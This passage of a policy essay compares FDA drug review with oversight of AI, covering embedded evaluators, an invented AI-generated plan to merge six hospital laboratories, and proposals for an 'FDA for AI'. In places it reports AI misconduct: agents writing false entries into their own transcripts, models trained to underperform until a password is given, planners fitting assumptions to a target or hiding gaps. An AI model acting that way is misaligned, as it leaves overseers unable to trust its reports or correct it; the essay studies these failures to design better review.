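How evaluators should be funded is also unsettled. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says evaluators need financial and operational independence from the company they assess. Yet Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

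On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each receives the access OpenAI considers necessary for that organisation's assessment. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they receive less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

Apollo's assignment resembles part of an FDA review, because both start with specific claims and look for evidence against them. A team of six will spend four months assessing, for example, whether OpenAI's models have tried to work against the company during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it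 independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

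All these arrangements are voluntary, so an AI company that refuses an evaluator's request can still release its model. A drug company that refuses the FDA access to its records can lose approval for its drug.

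## Which parts of drug review could be used on AI-generated plans

Someone reviewing a single AI-generated plan can refuse it until they have seen the records behind it, which METR and Apollo cannot do. They need no new law or company invitation to do this. Several parts of drug review are therefore easy to copy, and some would cost less for a plan than for a drug. Other parts depend on things a plan usually lacks, above all measured results.

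### A plan to merge six laboratories

An invented example shows how each part might work. A hospital group runs six laboratories that together cost $30 million a year, and it asks an AI system, the planner, to find savings. In 20 minutes the planner goes through 400 inputs, such as staff rosters, equipment leases, invoices and test counts. It proposes moving most of the work to one central laboratory and keeping a small room at each hospital for urgent tests.

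The planner's two-page summary gives a net saving of $4 million a year. It lists savings of $3.1 million on staff, $1.2 million on equipment and $0.9 million on supplies, minus an extra $1.2 million for couriers. The managers ask a colleague to review the plan before they decide.

| Part of drug review | Counterpart for the laboratory plan | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the applicant | The managers refuse the plan unless the evidence supports it | Yes |
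| Success criteria fixed in advance | The managers write down what a plan must achieve before the planner starts | Yes |
| Delivery of the underlying data | The reviewer gets the inputs, the forecast's formulas and the log | Yes |
| The reviewer's own analysis | The reviewer writes a separate summary and reruns the forecast | With changes, because there are no results to reanalyse |
| Inspection of source records | The reviewer compares inputs with originals that other people hold | With changes, because the planner may have written some of the records |
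| Preserved earlier versions | Software saves every draft and discarded option | Yes, and more easily |
| Penalties for false statements | The managers cancel the approval or make a claim against the supplier | Partly, because a fine doesn't deter a model |
| Public reasons | The managers give written reasons to the people the plan affects | With changes, because some details are private |

### What the plan has to prove

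The managers can adopt the FDA's rule that a gap in the evidence is reason enough to refuse approval. If the planner offers no evidence on how long urgent samples would take, the reviewer can reject the plan without proving that patients would wait too long.

If the merger would save $4 million a year, however, each month of delay caused by a refusal costs about $330,000. A planner can also respond to a request for evidence with 200 more pages in a few minutes, which makes the reviewer's job harder. The managers could therefore require each claim in the summary to link to a particular input, as the FDA does for draft labels.

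The managers should set the criteria before the planner starts. Here they require a plan to recover its one-off costs within three years and deliver 95% of urgent results within an hour. Without criteria set in advance, the planner can open its summary with whatever looks best, as the journal articles on failed antidepressant trials did. The laboratory summary opens with the annual saving and omits the $9 million it would cost to build and equip the central laboratory.

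If managers ask for a plan that saves $4 million, the planner may also adjust its assumptions until the forecast reaches that figure. The managers could withhold the savings target but still give the planner the limit on waiting times, which it needs to design the service.

### A separate summary and a second forecast

The reviewer can get the underlying data more easily than the FDA can, because the hospital group already owns most of it. The format also matters, as European regulators found when companies sent them patient data as PDF listings, so the reviewer needs the forecast as a working spreadsheet or program. If the planner produced the $4 million figure in running text, asking it again might give a different figure, and nobody could tell which assumption had changed.

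She writes her own one-page summary from the inputs before she reads the planner's. Hers includes the $9 million, which she found in a builder's estimate, and gives the share of urgent tests as 18%. The planner's summary leaves out the $9 million and gives the share as 10%. She might have missed these two problems if she had started from the planner's summary, as the aducanumab advisers had to start from a document that Biogen had helped to write.

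She can't read all 400 inputs closely, so her summary will leave things out too. Where the two summaries differ, she will know where to look, but not which one is right.

Next she runs the planner's spreadsheet unchanged and gets a saving of $4 million a year, which confirms only the arithmetic. Then she raises the share of urgent tests from 10% to 18%. Each extra percentage point requires about $0.2 million a year in additional hospital staff, so the saving falls to $2.4 million. The group would then need three years and nine months to recover the $9 million, instead of two years and three months, and the plan would miss the three-year limit.

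She can also work backwards, as FDA statisticians did with sotorasib's missing patients. The plan meets the limit only if no more than 15% of tests are urgent, and the saving disappears at 30%. There may be a reason for the plan's 10% figure, perhaps that doctors mark many tests as urgent when they could wait. A laboratory doctor should then decide which tests count as urgent.

### Checking the inputs against the originals

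A perfect rerun won't reveal that an input is false. Suppose eight of the 400 inputs are false because the planner misread an invoice or used last year's roster. If the reviewer checks 50 at random against the originals, her chance of missing all eight is 350/400 × 349/399 and so on for eight terms, or 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, she would need to check 124.

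Finding no false inputs is weak reassurance, because even if 20 of the 400 were false, a check of 50 would miss them all about 6% of the time. If the reviewer finds one, she should check more, because she would expect to find one in 50 if about eight of the 400 were false.

She can make better use of the same 50 checks by choosing some of the inputs deliberately, much as FDA inspectors choose the hospitals that contribute most to a result. If 20 inputs account for most of the saving, she checks all 20 and picks 30 more at random from the rest. Her chance of finding a false input is still 66% if errors are equally likely in any input, but she is now certain to check the ones where an error could make the plan fail.

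Original records are easier to trust in a drug trial because hospital staff, not the sponsor, write the patient charts. An AI planner may write some of its own evidence. For example, the plan's $1.2 million courier cost comes from a file called "courier quotes", which, according to the log, the planner created. The reviewer has to call the courier company, because checking the summary against the file would only compare two things the planner wrote. For payroll figures, she should get a fresh copy from the payroll office.

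The log has the same weakness if the planner can edit it. Some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. Separate software should write the log and store it where the planner has no permission to change it. The group can configure this once for all its plans.

### The versions nobody submitted

The log also shows that the planner tried 12 versions of the merger, with different sites and courier routes, and submitted the one with the largest forecast saving. Suppose none of the 12 would save money, but forecast errors give each a 5% chance of appearing to save at least $4 million. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version appears to save that much is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The planner would then submit whichever version appeared to save the most.

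If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the highest forecast among the 12 worthless versions would average just under $4 million. Real versions share many inputs, so their errors are correlated and the chance is lower than 46%. If the errors were identical, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single version.

A planner is more useful if it tries many versions, and doing so isn't misconduct. But the reviewer needs to know how many it tried. She can then test the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it, such as figures from a different year. If the errors in the new data are independent of those in the old data, a worthless winner has only a 5% chance of looking good again, so the overall chance of being misled falls from 46% to about 2%.

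Discarded versions are also worth reading because the managers might prefer one of them. For example, one of the 12 might save $2.9 million and keep full laboratories at the two busiest hospitals. The planner would have dropped it because it saved less than the chosen plan.

ChemoCentryx's first analysis of avacopan shows why the software should save versions automatically and list them with every submission. The FDA could not ask for the result of that analysis because it didn't know the result existed. The list should include refused plans too, because a planner can revise and resubmit one within minutes. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad plan, seven independent attempts have a 52% chance of getting it through. A reviewer who can see the six earlier refusals and the reasons for them is less likely to approve the plan by mistake on the seventh attempt.

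### False statements and written reasons

The managers can make their approval depend on the truth of the planner's statements, as US drug law does with drug companies' statements. If the courier "quote" turns out to be the planner's guess, the approval lapses and work on the merger stops. The condition should also cover omissions, to avoid a dispute like the one over avacopan.

Cancelling the approval protects the group only while it can still reverse the plan. Once it has dismissed the staff and given up the old buildings, cancelling won't reopen the laboratories. The managers could approve the plan in stages and leave the irreversible steps until last.

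The penalty mostly fails to deter a model, which has no money to lose and may keep no memory of the refusal, whereas a drug company loses money when it loses an approval, and its executives will remember. The group can instead penalize the model's supplier financially by writing accuracy requirements into its contract or by no longer buying the product. The supplier can then change the model's training, but this won't necessarily make the model more honest. For example, if the supplier rewards the model for getting plans approved, the model may learn to write summaries that reviewers like.

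Penalties can also discourage disclosure. If the managers refuse every plan that mentions unread files and approve those that don't, they will favour planners that conceal gaps. Most of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested already failed to disclose what they had missed.

Written reasons take little work to produce and are useful. The managers may need to keep salaries private, but they can share the rest with laboratory staff and doctors, who may know things that aren't in any of the 400 inputs. A technician might point out that the road to the central site floods every winter. The reviewer and the laboratory doctor should keep separate written opinions, because the FDA's combined reviews have made it harder for outsiders to see when its experts disagreed.

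### Forecasts, results and pilots

Unlike a drug application, the laboratory plan has no results yet, so even the best review can show only that the forecast follows from accurate inputs and reasonable assumptions. The FDA would be in the same position if it had to decide whether to approve the heart tablet using only the protocol and some laboratory chemistry.

The nearest thing to a trial is a small pilot. The group could merge two neighbouring laboratories for six months, using spare space in the larger one, and leave the other four as they are. Suppose the planner forecasts a 12% saving for the pair, and their costs fall by 9% during the pilot. Costs at the other four laboratories fall by 3% over the same months because supplies have become cheaper. The merger itself therefore probably saved about 6%, half the forecast.

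Without the four unmerged laboratories for comparison, the managers would have credited the merger with the whole 9%. They should also set the pilot's length and measures of success before it starts, for the same reasons as in a drug trial.

A pilot this small is still far weaker evidence than a trial with 2,000 patients. It may involve 100,000 blood tests, but it includes only one pair of laboratories, so one good manager could account for the difference. The managers might also pick the two laboratories that are easiest to merge. Choosing the pair at random from the suitable laboratories would prevent that, though it wouldn't enlarge the sample. Merging two laboratories also may not show what happens with six, because some savings and some congestion appear only at full scale.

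Some plans can't be piloted. A hospital can't test the sale of a building by selling half of it, and its flood evacuation plan has to work the first time. Other plans, such as one for a shared computer system, bring benefits only when everyone takes part, and some pilots could seriously harm someone.

The reviewer can then test the planner on a past decision, such as the group's merger of its pharmacies five years ago. She gives it the records from before the merger, asks for a forecast and compares that with what happened. She has to remove later documents that reveal the outcome, and one successful forecast could be luck. If the group also records the forecast for every plan it approves, it will know after 30 or 40 plans whether the savings the planner forecasts usually happen. By then it will have carried out some bad plans, so it should start with small plans.

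### Less knowledge and less time

FDA reviewers are specialists who have usually seen many similar drugs, whereas the person reviewing the laboratory plan may know less about laboratories than the planner appears to. She can still check whether a quote exists or a total adds up, but she will find it harder to notice that the planner has compared the wrong things. When AI agents wrote research papers for Kirgis and colleagues, the agents kept honest records, but it took an expert to see that the experiments couldn't support the conclusion.

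The FDA may soon have this difficulty with medical devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that FDA reviewers can still assess most of these devices, because they do narrow tasks with fixed algorithms, and people can examine how those algorithms reach a result. The agency had not authorised any generative device, and the paper does not settle whether the agency's methods would work on one.

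The managers can divide the review, with a laboratory doctor judging the waiting times and an accountant the costs. They can also have a second AI system look for faults, but it should supply objections that a person can check rather than a verdict. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check, people rejected many claims about agents' work that an AI model had accepted. If nobody available can follow a step that the saving depends on, the burden of proof gives the managers a reason to refuse the plan, although they will lose some good plans this way.

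The other limit is time. FDA reviewers have months for each application, but an AI planner could produce 40 plans in a day. If each plan took two hours to review, ten people would have to work full time to keep up, and they would soon start skimming.

The effort spent on review should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the group could undo it. New courier timetables can go ahead after a brief look, but a random one in ten should get a full review so that the managers learn how often the planner is wrong. The laboratory merger deserves several weeks of review. The builders would need much longer than that anyway, so the planner's speed is no reason to hurry the decision.

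### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The published arguments about an "FDA for AI" concern approving models before release, not individual plans. Knowing whether a model was approved or failed a safety test would not tell a reviewer whether a particular plan it wrote was sound. But the arguments cover many of the parts of drug review considered here.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed scheme based mainly on how the US certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan tests for each. After training, the developer would run the tests and the regulator would verify the results. The regulator could also repeat a random or secret sample of the tests to catch fraud.

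The regulator would also have to check that the developer released the model that was tested. Developers can train a model to seem less capable until someone enters a password. The managers have a similar problem after they approve a plan, because the agent carrying it out may skip steps.

*Certified Safe* cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on how hard it is to write a complete list of requirements for risks this new, and on the danger that companies will report false results. It also quotes their explanation that drug companies mostly behave well with the FDA because they earn more from new drugs than from old ones, and so will need the agency's approval again. AI developers have a similar incentive, since new models are soon out of date. This supports penalizing the planner's supplier,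 but gives no reason to expect the planner itself to respond to penalties.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the comparison with the FDA "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency. It values the FDA's own analysis of company data, which sometimes contradicts the company. It also argues that the FDA's real strength is its control over who may sell a drug, since fines may not deter large technology companies, which can treat them as "a budget line".

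The institute thinks FDA methods suit a particular use of AI better than a general-purpose model. A regulator can test a drug against an agreed endpoint, but the maker of a general-purpose model may make no specific claim to test. By that reasoning, these methods should suit a single plan even better. The laboratory plan includes a specific saving and a deadline for it, so the managers can check whether the saving was made on time.

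In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said some new AI models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary review and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains.

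Much of the argument since then has been about what a regulator could test. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that nobody can estimate the probability of failures in generative AI, so a certificate would give "a false sense of security". Just Security accepts that tests for many harms are poor, but supports binding review for hacking, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. The same distinction is useful for plans. A reviewer can check whether urgent results arrive within an hour, but can't easily check a goal like "better cooperation between hospitals", which could mean almost anything.

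Opponents also say that approval would be too slow. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often build a model in months. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for FDA-style approval that October (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*), a critic quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي* replied that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, whereas a model is outdated in six months. But most of those ten years go into developing and testing the drug, and the FDA's own review takes about a year.

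Introducing requirements gradually would reduce the delay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs. Later, they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval for some runs. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI scheme could be more flexible than older approval systems, because Congress could leave detailed rules to an agency.

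Any such agency would need people who understand the models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, warns that enforcement will be weak if the only capable auditors work for the companies. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory review, says the $15 million budget of the government's AI testing centre is too small for systematic work. A hospital group also lacks independent auditors if only the supplier of its planner can explain how the forecasts work.

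Castro's other main objection is that officials would use approval for political ends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares this concern and opposes FDA-style approval. But in July 2026 it argued that the informal system was in some ways worse. The government had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable model off the market for weeks without publishing a standard the model had failed. A formal process would at least have required the government to give its reasons publicly and allowed an appeal.

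The competing proposals also differ on who has to prove what. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* praises the FDA's system because the developer has to show that its product is safe and works. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress. Under the bill, developers would have to test their models and admit outside evaluators, but the government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would require evaluation before release, according to Tam's *United States*.
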